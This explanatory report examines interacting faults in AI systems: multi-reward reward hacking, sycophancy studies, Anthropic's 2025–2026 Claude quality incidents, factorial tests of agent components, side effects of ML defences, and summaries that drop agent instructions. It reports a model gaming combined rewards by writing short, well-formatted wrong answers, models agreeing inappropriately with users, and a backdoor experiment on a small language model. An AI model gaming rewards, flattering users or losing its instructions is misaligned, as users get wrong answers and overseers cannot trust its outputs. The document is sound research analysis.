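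Sycophancy persists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages. Without a user profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the messages were written to invite agreement. An informal trial for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found a milder form. ChatGPT partly agreed with the writer's claim that social media had made people happier, then answered "Broadly, yes" when he claimed the opposite in a new conversation.

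### Safer ways to combine reward signals

A weighted sum lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, says that such a reward "describes a good agent without requiring one". Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded an extreme case in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded a model equally for correct answers, correct format and suitable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Each reward measured something desirable, so checking the rewards one by one would not have exposed the problem.

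During training, their remedy gives more weight to rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. For one model, average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adjustable weights. The format score was lower with adjustable weights, at 70.2% against 94.4% with fixed weights. Lu and Jiang propose a similar method, which raises a reward's weight when that reward no longer rises clearly with the total score. It reduced the loss of accuracy in several experiments but did not prevent a collapse in another, where a model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about four. Both methods add another controller to the training process, and developers would have to test how it interacts with the rest.

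*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other options, including a strict order of priority and fixed limits on some rewards. In the worked example, developers could reject any reply that scores below 0.8 on the primary signal. The flattering reply scores 0.6, so it would fail however many new signals they added. Such a limit resembles the A330's protection against high angles of attack, and it also depends on a correct measurement. If a flattering reply mistakenly received 0.85 on the primary signal, it would pass.

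Shapira and colleagues would instead subtract a penalty when a reply agrees with a user's mistake. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps this stage of training from making the model more sycophantic, but they have not tested the full method. It requires a detector that can distinguish agreement from neutrality, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's errors. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking the behaviour that a combination of rewards produces, as well as the reliability of each component. For the April update, that check would have required a sycophancy test, which OpenAI's release process did not yet include.

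## Anthropic's quality faults of 2025 and 2026: a workaround that hid a second fault

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained that it had become worse. Both times the company eventually found several causes. In 2025 they were in the servers and software that run the model, and in 2026 they were in Claude Code, a harness that lets the model work as a programming agent. Unlike OpenAI, which never showed which of its changes made GPT-4o sycophantic, Anthropic published dates and symptoms for each fault, so readers can work out which faults interacted and which only happened at the same time. Both accounts are the company's own, and outsiders cannot check most of the details.

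One of the 2025 faults had been in the software for months. A workaround for a different problem had hidden it, and it appeared only when engineers removed the workaround.

### From a request to the next word

A request to Claude passes through several layers. A router sends it to a pool of servers, and some pools have special settings, such as those for very long inputs. The servers use Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A compiler translates the engineers' code into instructions for each chip and rearranges the calculations to make them faster. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says Anthropic aims to provide the same quality of answer on any hardware.

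The chips calculate a probability for every token that could come next, and a selection program then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program should always take the most probable token. At higher settings, it draws at random only from the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 99%.

Finding the most likely tokens is slow because the model is spread over tens of chips that have to compare their results. Anthropic therefore used a fast approximate search on its TPUs. Such a search can make mistakes, which hardly matter among the least probable tokens but are much worse at the top of the list. For example, if the text so far is "The capital of France is" and "Paris" has a probability of 90%, a fault that drops "Paris" leaves the program to choose among tokens that share the remaining 10%.

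### Misrouted requests and stray characters

On 5 August 2025, the router began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could take a million tokens of input. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally sent many more short requests to these long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

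The jump from 0.8% to 16% came from an interaction between the routing error and the load-balancing change. The load-balancing change would presumably have done no harm if the router had been sorting requests correctly, and the routing error might have stayed small without that change. Misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

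About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had far more because the routing was "sticky": after a server had answered one message, it usually got the follow-ups too. If 1,000 users each sent 50 messages and 0.8% were misrouted, 400 messages would be affected. If each message were routed independently, those 400 would be spread over about 330 users, most of them affected only once. If every user stayed with the first server, all 400 would come from eight users. Real traffic was somewhere in between, so two people using the same model on the same day could accurately report opposite experiences.

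On 25 August, engineers installed a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API, the interface that programs use to access its models. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected.

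### The workaround and the fault beneath it

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround for that case, and by August 2025 they had traced the problem to rounding.

The model calculates probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor works naturally with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler converts some of the calculations to 32 bits for speed. Two steps that should agree on the top token can then be comparing differently rounded numbers. Suppose the top token's probability is 0.4012. The nearest 16-bit number is about 0.4004. If one step records the maximum as 0.4012 and the next keeps only tokens that reach it, using 16-bit values, the top token misses the cut by 0.0008 and disappears. (The numbers and the two steps are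 a simplification.)

The compiler was working as designed in this respect. A default setting allows the extra precision, but the selection code was not written to handle it. Engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deployed it on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). Because they believed they had fixed the root cause, they also removed the December workaround.

They had correctly identified the cause of the rounding problem, but the approximate search had a separate fault deeper in the compiler. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it returned completely wrong results and could drop the top token. The workaround had been compensating for this fault too, without anyone knowing.

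| Period | Rounding mismatch | Fault in approximate search | Workaround | Result on TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the workaround | Present | Not known | None | Top token sometimes missing |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | Present | Present | In place | Looks normal |
| From 25 or 26 August 2025 | Repaired | Present | Removed | Top token sometimes missing on some models |
| After the final repair | Repaired | Gone, with an exact search | Removed | Normal |

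The workaround masked the faulty search, as the autopilot masked uneven thrust on Sriwijaya Air 182. This was also an interaction, because visible harm required both the faulty search and the removal of the workaround. Anyone looking only at the dates would think the August rewrite had created the fault.

Engineers had good reason to remove the workaround, since old patches make code harder to understand. But they might have found the second fault sooner if they had kept the workaround for a while after fixing the rounding mismatch and counted how often it still changed the chosen token. With the mismatch fixed, that count should have been zero.

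The search fault was hard to catch because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Engineers eventually wrote a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, and sent it to the team at Google that had developed the search method. They then switched to an exact search, which had once been too slow. During the investigation, they had found that it no longer was.

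### Three faults that looked like one decline

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety tests and performance measurements, and tried changes on a small group of users, but none of these checks exposed the faults. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that loses the token "Paris" might write "located on the Seine: Paris" and still be marked correct. This recovery is another form of compensation, and a test that scores only final answers cannot detect it.

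Complaints increased, but early in August they were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. When they rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not at first connect the rise with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

Anthropic reported its diagnosis in stages. On 9 September, its *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's public status page, listed the routing error and a fault whose dates match the search fault. It did not mention the stray characters, although engineers had reversed the change that caused them a week earlier. Three days later, after users had reported problems that fitted the search fault, the company added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by it. Anthropic published its full account of all three faults on 17 September.

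The causes were hardest to identify on Sonnet 4, because all three faults may have affected it in the last days of August. Other models gave clearer evidence. Of the three faults, Haiku 3.5 had only the search fault, and Opus 4.1 had only the stray characters. The routing error could also be distinguished by platform, because it was the only one of the three to reach Amazon's and Google's services. Engineers never reproduced the search fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so nobody knows how much of that model's trouble the search fault caused.

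Apart from the load-balancing change and the removed workaround, nothing suggests that these faults depended on or worsened each other. The faults overlapped because the routing error lasted about a month, and engineers introduced the other two before anyone had fixed it.

Afterwards the company added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of the model from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system, which could have caught the routing error, and to build tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

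### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 faults arose one layer higher, in the harness. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three changes to Claude Code as the causes, some of which also affected other products built on the same software. Programs that used the model directly through the API were unaffected.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
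|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Clearing of old reasoning in idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster restart | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Less text from the wordy new model Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

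Reasoning effort determines how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately and announced it to users inside the program. The change worked as designed, but Anthropic had misjudged what its users wanted. It added notices to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed with the default.

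The fault that cleared old reasoning was an ordinary programming error, though its effects spread through several components. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits. To save work, the API keeps recently processed text in a temporary store called a cache. It discards this text when a session goes idle, and must then process everything again at the next request. Engineers decided that if a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code should drop the old reasoning once, then send the full history as before.

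Instead, it kept dropping all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, it dropped even the reasoning behind the current step. (Context compaction also shortens an agent's record, but it leaves a summary.) The model continued with less and less information about why it had started. Each deletion also prevented the cache from being reused, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. The same fault probably caused both the complaints about forgetfulness and the complaints about limits.

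### What combined and what only overlapped

The lower effort setting and the loss of reasoning overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. Anyone who resumed an old session in that period could have been affected by both. The two faults may have made each other worse, but Anthropic reports no evidence of that. The company added the instruction to be brief six days after it repaired the clearing error, so the instruction cannot have interacted with the earlier changes, except perhaps for people still running an old version. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* says the three changes "combined" to produce the decline. Users' complaints did reflect all three, but no one has shown that the changes interacted in the software.

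The instruction to be brief may have interacted with other parts of the system prompt. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic says that it hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". The published evidence comes from a test in which engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing a line shows its effect only while the rest of the prompt is present, so this test cannot show whether the combination mattered.

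In the clearest interaction in this episode, two unrelated experiments delayed the diagnosis by making the clearing error hard to reproduce. One concerned message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the version that customers had. As with the December workaround, a change made for another purpose hid a fault, though this time many users still encountered it.

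### What users could see from outside

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that she analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude had stopped reading files before acting and now tended to edit first. This pattern is harder to dismiss than a complaint that answers feel worse.

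Her explanation was less certain. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she found that performance had fallen as Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that this change affected only the display. He added that the hidden reasoning was also missing from the session files on users' computers, so an analysis of those files could wrongly conclude that the model had not reasoned. If he is right, the timing was a coincidence, and the display change had also made Laurenzo's data incomplete.

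Anthropic's explanation also fits the timing poorly. Laurenzo's analysis put most of the fall in reasoning in February, before any of the three changes. Cherny suggested another possible cause, adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason and had become the default on 9 February. About five hours later he had better evidence, from five problem sessions that a user had sent in. He reported that every request in them had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The model had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. But AWS, which also sells access to Claude, tells developers that the model always reasons at high effort.

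Per-request records like these are far more useful than dates for separating causes, although five sessions are a small sample. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the sessions soon posted more failures. Anthropic's account of 23 April does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, so part of what users noticed may still be unexplained.

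Other theories were circulating by then. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the possibility that people had become used to the model and noticed its flaws more. Some users posted benchmark scores that seemed to show a collapse. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of questions, and he found only small differences where the questions overlapped.

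Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The three changes fit that theory, since each reduced the amount of text the model had to write or read. Anthropic told Fortune that its infrastructure was stretched but that the problems had specific technical causes (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Both explanations can be true, because a company short of capacity has more reason to try such savings. Logs can show what a change did but give little evidence of why someone made it.

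Anthropic has also said repeatedly that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it later placed hidden limits on some requests to its model Fable 5 about developing advanced language models. The limits were in place for two days in June 2026. The Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives the company's estimate that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic dropped the practice, and a spokesman later called it a mistake. The limits were a safety measure, but an affected user would have received a worse answer without being told.

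### Small losses and noisy tests

The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% loss is easy to miss. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by agents at a standard set of programming tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

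With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a true loss of 3 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging eight runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.75 points, which makes the same loss easy to detect. But more runs help only if the test measures what got worse. Anthropic's tests before the release showed no loss, and engineers found the drop when they tried a broader set.

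Repeating tests would not have exposed the clearing error either, because the error occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and automated tests rarely wait that long. It passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm it.

The company's changes follow fairly directly from these failures. More of its staff must now use the same version of Claude Code as customers, without internal experiments. Every change to the system prompt must pass a broad set of tests on each model, and engineers continue to remove lines one by one to measure each one's effect. Changes that might make the model less capable will reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

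Anthropic also reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the clearing error when given access to all the related code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories, because the error arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the model's stored reasoning. But in this test, the engineers already knew which change was faulty and which code the reviewer needed to see.

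## Experiments that switch AI components on and off

Anthropic's line-by-line test of Claude Code's system prompt could not show whether the lines interacted. Researchers have now tried every combination of components in small AI agents, and have run related tests on defences for machine-learning models. They often describe an effect as "interference" or "interaction" when it may be the side effect of a single component.

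### The interaction contrast

In a factorial experiment, researchers test a system with every combination of its components switched on or off. Two components need four versions, three need eight and five need 32. If f is the score of a version, the interaction contrast for components A and B is

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The contrast is the gain from adding B when A is present, minus the gain from adding B when A is absent. Suppose an agent scores 50 with neither component, 60 with A and 55 with B. If it scores 65 with both, the contrast is 65 − 60 − 55 + 50 = 0, and the two effects add up. If it scores 40 with both, the contrast is −25, because each component helps alone but together they lower the score below 50. An experiment that starts from the full system and removes one component at a time never measures the score with neither, so it can't show whether a component is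 harmful by itself or only in combination with the other.

The contrast also depends on what f measures. In the earlier example with two invented reward signals, the contrast is zero when f is the candid reply's lead, but about 86 percentage points when f is the share of flattering replies after 100 rounds of training.

### Five agent components in 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers commonly add to agents. Each is a block of text in the system prompt, a few hundred characters long:

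- planning, which tells the model to plan its search before each action;
- tools, which gives it commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer;
- memory, which tells it to keep track of what it has found and what is missing;
- structured reasoning, which tells it to set out the evidence, the gaps and the next step;
- reflection, which tells it to ask after each result whether it is any closer.

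The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and 100 mathematics problems from GSM8K, with at most four reasoning steps each. Liu scored HotpotQA answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct words. The study covers 118 configurations and more than 32,000 evaluations, including runs on four other models. Liu repeated 16 of the HotpotQA versions with ten seeds, the starting values for the random choices in a run.

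Over the ten seeds, the agent averaged 0.233 on HotpotQA with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. Tools alone did better on eight of the ten seeds. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.010 to 0.102, so the loss is probably real but could be small. All ten of the larger sets of components in Liu's table averaged less than tools alone, though for four of them the difference could easily be due to chance.

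On GSM8K, the best set of components was tools, reasoning and reflection, which solved 43 of the 100 problems. All five components together solved 24, and tools alone solved 22. Most of the drop from 43 to 24 came from planning, since the other four components solved 42 without it. These results come from a single seed.

Liu warns that developers cannot find the best set of components by adding one at a time, claiming that adding any one component to tools lowered the mathematics score. The published scores contradict this. Tools with reflection solved 33 problems, and adding reasoning to that pair gives the best set.

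### How noise can pass for an interaction

Liu ran all 32 versions with one seed before repeating some of them. The table shows how reasoning and reflection affected an agent that already had tools.

| Added to tools | HotpotQA score, one seed | Mean of ten seeds | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| Reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.044 |
| Reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.028 |
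| Both | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.027 |
| Interaction contrast | 0.126 | 0.045 | – |

On the first seed, reasoning and reflection each appear to do clear harm alone but almost none together. The contrast is 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = 0.126. Over ten seeds, it is 0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = 0.045, just over a third as large.

A contrast contains the random errors of four scores. If those errors are independent, the standard deviation of the contrast on a single seed is √(0.039² + 0.044² + 0.028² + 0.027²), or about 0.07. A true contrast of 0.045 could therefore easily appear as 0.126 in one run. Averaging ten seeds reduces the standard deviation to about 0.022, so 0.045 is about two standard deviations from zero. This is weak evidence for an interaction, although it would be stronger if the errors of the four versions partly cancelled.

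Searching for large effects makes the problem worse. Five components form ten pairs, and each pair has a contrast for each of the eight combinations of the other three components. That gives 80 noisy contrasts, and some will look large by chance. With tools present, the contrast for reasoning and reflection was 0.126 with nothing else added, 0.151 with planning, 0.006 with memory and 0.036 with both planning and memory, all on the same seed.

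Liu's largest interaction, about 0.17, is among reasoning, reflection and tools. It equals the contrast for reasoning and reflection with tools (0.126) minus the same contrast without tools (−0.048). Liu calls this result exploratory, and its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352. Replacing 0.126 with the ten-seed figure reduces the estimate to about 0.09. On GSM8K, the three-way effect was close to zero.

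Liu also found reversals, in which a component lowers the score of one set of components and raises that of another. On the first seed, adding reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.067, but adding it to planning, tools and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Over ten seeds, that four-component set averaged 0.170, the lowest of the 11 sets in Liu's table. Liu gives no ten-seed average for planning, tools and reflection alone, so it is unclear whether the reversal persists over ten seeds.

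### Interference without interaction

Liu defines interference as any case in which adding a component lowers the score. By that definition, a component that always lowers the score by 0.03 interferes with every set, even if its contrast with every other component is zero. Such a component is harmful on its own, and a developer could discover this without testing combinations. In the opening example, however, each of the two controllers worked well until the other came on.

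Liu's regression suggests that most of the interference is the simple kind. A model that gives each component one fixed effect explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raises this to 93.7%, but the larger model predicts scores left out of the fit less well (74.8% against 87.2%). Liu concludes that the effects are "primarily additive" and that developers can assess components independently.

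The same paper emphasises the sign reversals and warns against ranking components by quality, because a component's value depends on what else is present. A developer can test each component once and drop the harmful ones if the effects add up, but has to test combinations if their signs reverse.

A calculation from Liu's 32 scores shows that the presence or absence of tools alone explains about 86% of the variation. The additive model therefore fits well mostly because tools matter so much, and its fit is weak evidence of how the other four components combine. Even the effect of tools is partly artificial, because the tools block contains the command for submitting an answer. Liu acknowledges this, and also that none of the 20 largest anomalies, 18 of which were reversals, was significant after correction for the 325 comparisons. Interactions among the other components may exist, but the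 study does not establish them.

### Short prompts and small models

Because the components are only text, their effects depend on wording. Liu wrote three versions of the prompts, and in each, tools alone scored higher than all five components together, by 3%, 20% and 13%. The ranking of the other sets changed considerably between versions. In a preliminary test, the order of the blocks mattered even more: the best order of planning and tools scored 62% higher than the worst. A difference measured with one version of the prompts may therefore not apply to another.

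Liu tested whether prompt length alone caused the losses by comparing real components with meaningless text of the same length. Agents with two real components scored 0.198, and agents with the padding scored 0.031. But agents without tools also scored about 0.031, so the padded agents probably had no tools. A better test would have added padding to an agent with tools.

The losses were smaller in more capable models. In Llama-3.1-70B, adding reflection to tools raised the HotpotQA score from 0.369 to 0.441, although it had lowered the score in the 8-billion-parameter model. With all five components switched on, the 70B model scored 0.372. The contrast for reasoning and reflection with tools was −0.022. Liu ran a compressed version of the 70B model, with only one seed.

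Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, scored about the same with tools alone (0.396) as with all five components (0.398). Liu suggests that unnecessary components do less harm to more capable models. This is plausible, but Liu tested only eight sets of components on 100 questions, and a score of 0.4 suggests that something the components didn't affect was limiting the model. The experiments are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which work on much longer tasks. An agent limited to four steps also never builds up a record long enough for a harness to summarise, so it cannot lose its instructions that way.

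### Defences and the risks they were not built for

Developers also add components to protect machine-learning models, and they usually test each defence only against the risk it targets. In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed how seven kinds of defence affect eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. They propose that two shared causes, overfitting and memorisation, explain most of the side effects.

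A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training record. Duddu and colleagues measure it as

P(correct answer, if the record was in training) − P(correct answer, if it was not)

For example, if a model labels an unusual photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the model's memorisation of that photograph is 0.75. A defence that increases memorisation may expose private data, even if its designers meant only to stop a different attack.

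To predict a defence's side effect on a risk, a developer looks for factors that affect both, such as model size or the amount of training data. A factor that changes both in the same direction suggests that the defence will raise the risk, while one that changes them in opposite directions suggests that the defence will lower it.

The factors often lead to conflicting predictions. For example, adversarial training makes a model resist deliberately altered inputs, and membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Of the six factors they share in the framework, four suggest that adversarial training should lower the risk of membership inference and two suggest that it should raise it. Experiments show that the defence usually raises the risk. Duddu and colleagues predict this correctly by giving most weight to the factor that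 membership inference exploits, which is how differently the model treats its training data and other data. That choice is sensible, but it requires expert judgement, and in this case researchers already knew the result.

New predictions are a better test of the framework. Duddu and colleagues found 14 pairs of defence and risk that nobody had studied. They tested the framework's predictions for two of them, for which they already had the code. One prediction was that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct private inputs from its outputs. They report that their experiments confirmed both predictions.

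Their survey also describes a repair that moves a problem elsewhere. Removing unusual records from the training data is meant to protect privacy, because these records are especially vulnerable to membership inference. But the retrained model then memorises other records, which become more vulnerable than before. Similarly, when AWS engineers cleared a backlog in server management during the October 2025 outage, another formed in the system that configures the network.

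### Adversarial training and privacy

An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a model give a wrong answer. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each training picture and trains the model to classify the changed picture correctly. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured how adversarial training affects membership inference. A person's presence in the training data can itself be sensitive, for example if the data came from a hospital's patients.

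The table shows their results for CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour pictures. The attacker had to decide whether each picture came from the training data. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The second and third methods are forms of adversarial training.

| Training method | Correct on new pictures | Correct on new pictures under attack | Best membership inference |
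|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 57.43% |
| Trained only on altered pictures | 87.25% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| Also trained to answer alike on original and altered pictures | 87.99% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

Song and colleagues measure the attacker's success as an advantage over guessing, 2 × (accuracy − 0.5). With the first form of adversarial training, this advantage rose from 14.86% to 51.34%.

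The privacy loss arises because the algorithm can only train the model to resist attacks on pictures in the training data. After the first form of adversarial training, the model correctly classified 96.08% of its training pictures under attack, but only 46.61% of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter a picture and guess that it was in the training data if the model still classifies it correctly. This rule would be right in (96.08% + 53.39%)/2 ≈ 74.7% of cases, almost as often as the best method in the experiment. After ordinary training, the model misclassifies every picture under attack, so the rule would do no better than chance.

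The two forms of adversarial training protected almost equally well against altered pictures, but the second leaked much less about which pictures were in the training data. The loss of privacy therefore depends on how developers make a model robust. Song and colleagues set the attacker's threshold to give the highest accuracy, so their figures describe a worst case. They tested small image classifiers, which are far simpler than current language models.

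This involves only one defence, so it is closer to coupling, although researchers call it an unintended interaction. To test whether two defences interact, researchers would need four versions of the model, with neither defence, only the first, only the second, and both. They would then check whether adding one defence has a different effect when the other is present.

### Tests on defended language models

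Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, applied this kind of test to language models. They trained 18 defended models and took another 14 from the developers of the defences. The models had 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and many belonged to older families such as Llama 2. The researchers measured risks that each model's defence did not target and compared them with the same risks in the undefended model.

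Of the 166 comparisons the researchers kept, 83 showed a significant increase in another risk, 45 showed a significant decrease, and 38 were inconclusive. The researchers' own models showed 42 increases and 37 decreases, while the models from other developers showed 41 increases and eight decreases.

Whether a side effect was good or bad often depended on the model. One method of training against harmful answers made Llama-3.2-1B's judgements about privacy differ 28.3% more from people's, but made those of two other models differ slightly less. A developer therefore cannot assume that a side effect measured in one model will be the same in another.

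The statistics are weaker evidence about what caused the side effects. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight of the 166 comparisons would be significant by chance even if no defence had any effect. Each comparison also ran the same two trained models five times, varying only the randomness in their answers. A significant result therefore shows that those two models differ, but retraining the defended model might produce a different side effect.

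Meng and colleagues partly addressed this with controls. They took four cases in which a defence had raised another risk, and instead gave each undefended model a similar amount of training on school mathematics. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two, though less than with the defence. In one of the latter cases, the mathematics training increased compliance with harmful requests by 19.9%, compared with 56.3% for the defence. Some of the measured side effects may therefore come from further training of any kind.

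One test can miss a side effect of a defence that another test reveals. A version of the Mistral model trained to forget harmful knowledge was no more likely than the original to comply with direct requests for private information. But it leaked 60.1% more when researchers used prompts designed to extract email addresses from the training data.

Meng and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models and identified neurons, small units in the network, whose activity affected the targeted risk and the other risk in opposite directions. When they kept defence training from directly changing the parameters attached to those neurons, the increase in the other risk shrank by at least 35% in five selected cases. In one of these, the other risk ended up lower than in the undefended model. The defences still met the researchers' goal for the targeted risk. This suggests that some side effects come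 from parts of the network that affect both risks, a more specific explanation than overfitting or memorisation.

### The Amulet library

Researchers often test defences with different data and attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library that puts attacks, defences and measurements for eight risks into a common format. A developer can use the library to test a defence against risks it was not designed for.

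In one experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model they had adapted to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They added a meaningless trigger word to some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences the attacker's chosen label. The model learned to give that label whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers then repeated the training with differential privacy, a defence meant to protect private data by limiting the influence of each training record and adding random noise. This defence also affected the backdoor.

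| Altered training sentences | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, strict differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | Almost 100% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

The privacy defence almost eliminated the backdoor with 67 altered sentences but was practically useless with 3,367, because limiting the influence of each record does not stop thousands of records from pushing the model in the same direction. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 95.8% to between 88% and 90%. A developer who tested only one number of altered sentences could have judged the defence either excellent or worthless, depending on the number.

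Adversarial training had no consistent effect on attempts to infer people's race or sex. Waheed and colleagues suggest that it may make a model easier to copy, because copies often agreed more closely with the original as the adversarial training became stronger. But their comparison didn't include copies of undefended models. In a separate experiment in the same paper, copies of undefended models agreed with the original on 99.1% of census records and 86.5% of CIFAR10 pictures. With adversarial training, agreement was 95% to 98% on the census data and 79% to 87% on CIFAR10, so these two datasets show no sign that the defence made copying easier.

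Amulet cannot yet train a model with both adversarial training and differential privacy, because each changes the training process. This pair would be a good subject for a factorial experiment, since adversarial training tends to make membership inference easier and differential privacy limits it. Developers who want to know whether the two defences interact would have to write their own code to train a model with both.

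## Automatic summaries that drop an AI agent's instructions

The agents in Liu's experiments finished before their records needed compaction, which means replacing the record with a summary. An agent that works for hours may have its record compacted many times. If a summary leaves out an instruction, such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent can continue the task without following it.

### Why a harness shortens the record

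Each time an agent calls its model, the harness must send the whole working record: the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of tool calls. The context window, measured in tokens, is the largest input the model can process at once. A few long files or a full mailbox can use up much of it.

The harness therefore compacts the record when its length reaches a set share of the window. With a window of 128,000 tokens and a threshold of 80%, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. Many harnesses start compacting when the window is 90% to 95% full, and others start earlier, partly because models reason less well over very long inputs.

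The full record usually stays in storage, but summarising it again for every request would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token record would cost $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices and take about 26 minutes to write. Most harnesses instead summarise once and discard the old text from the model's input.

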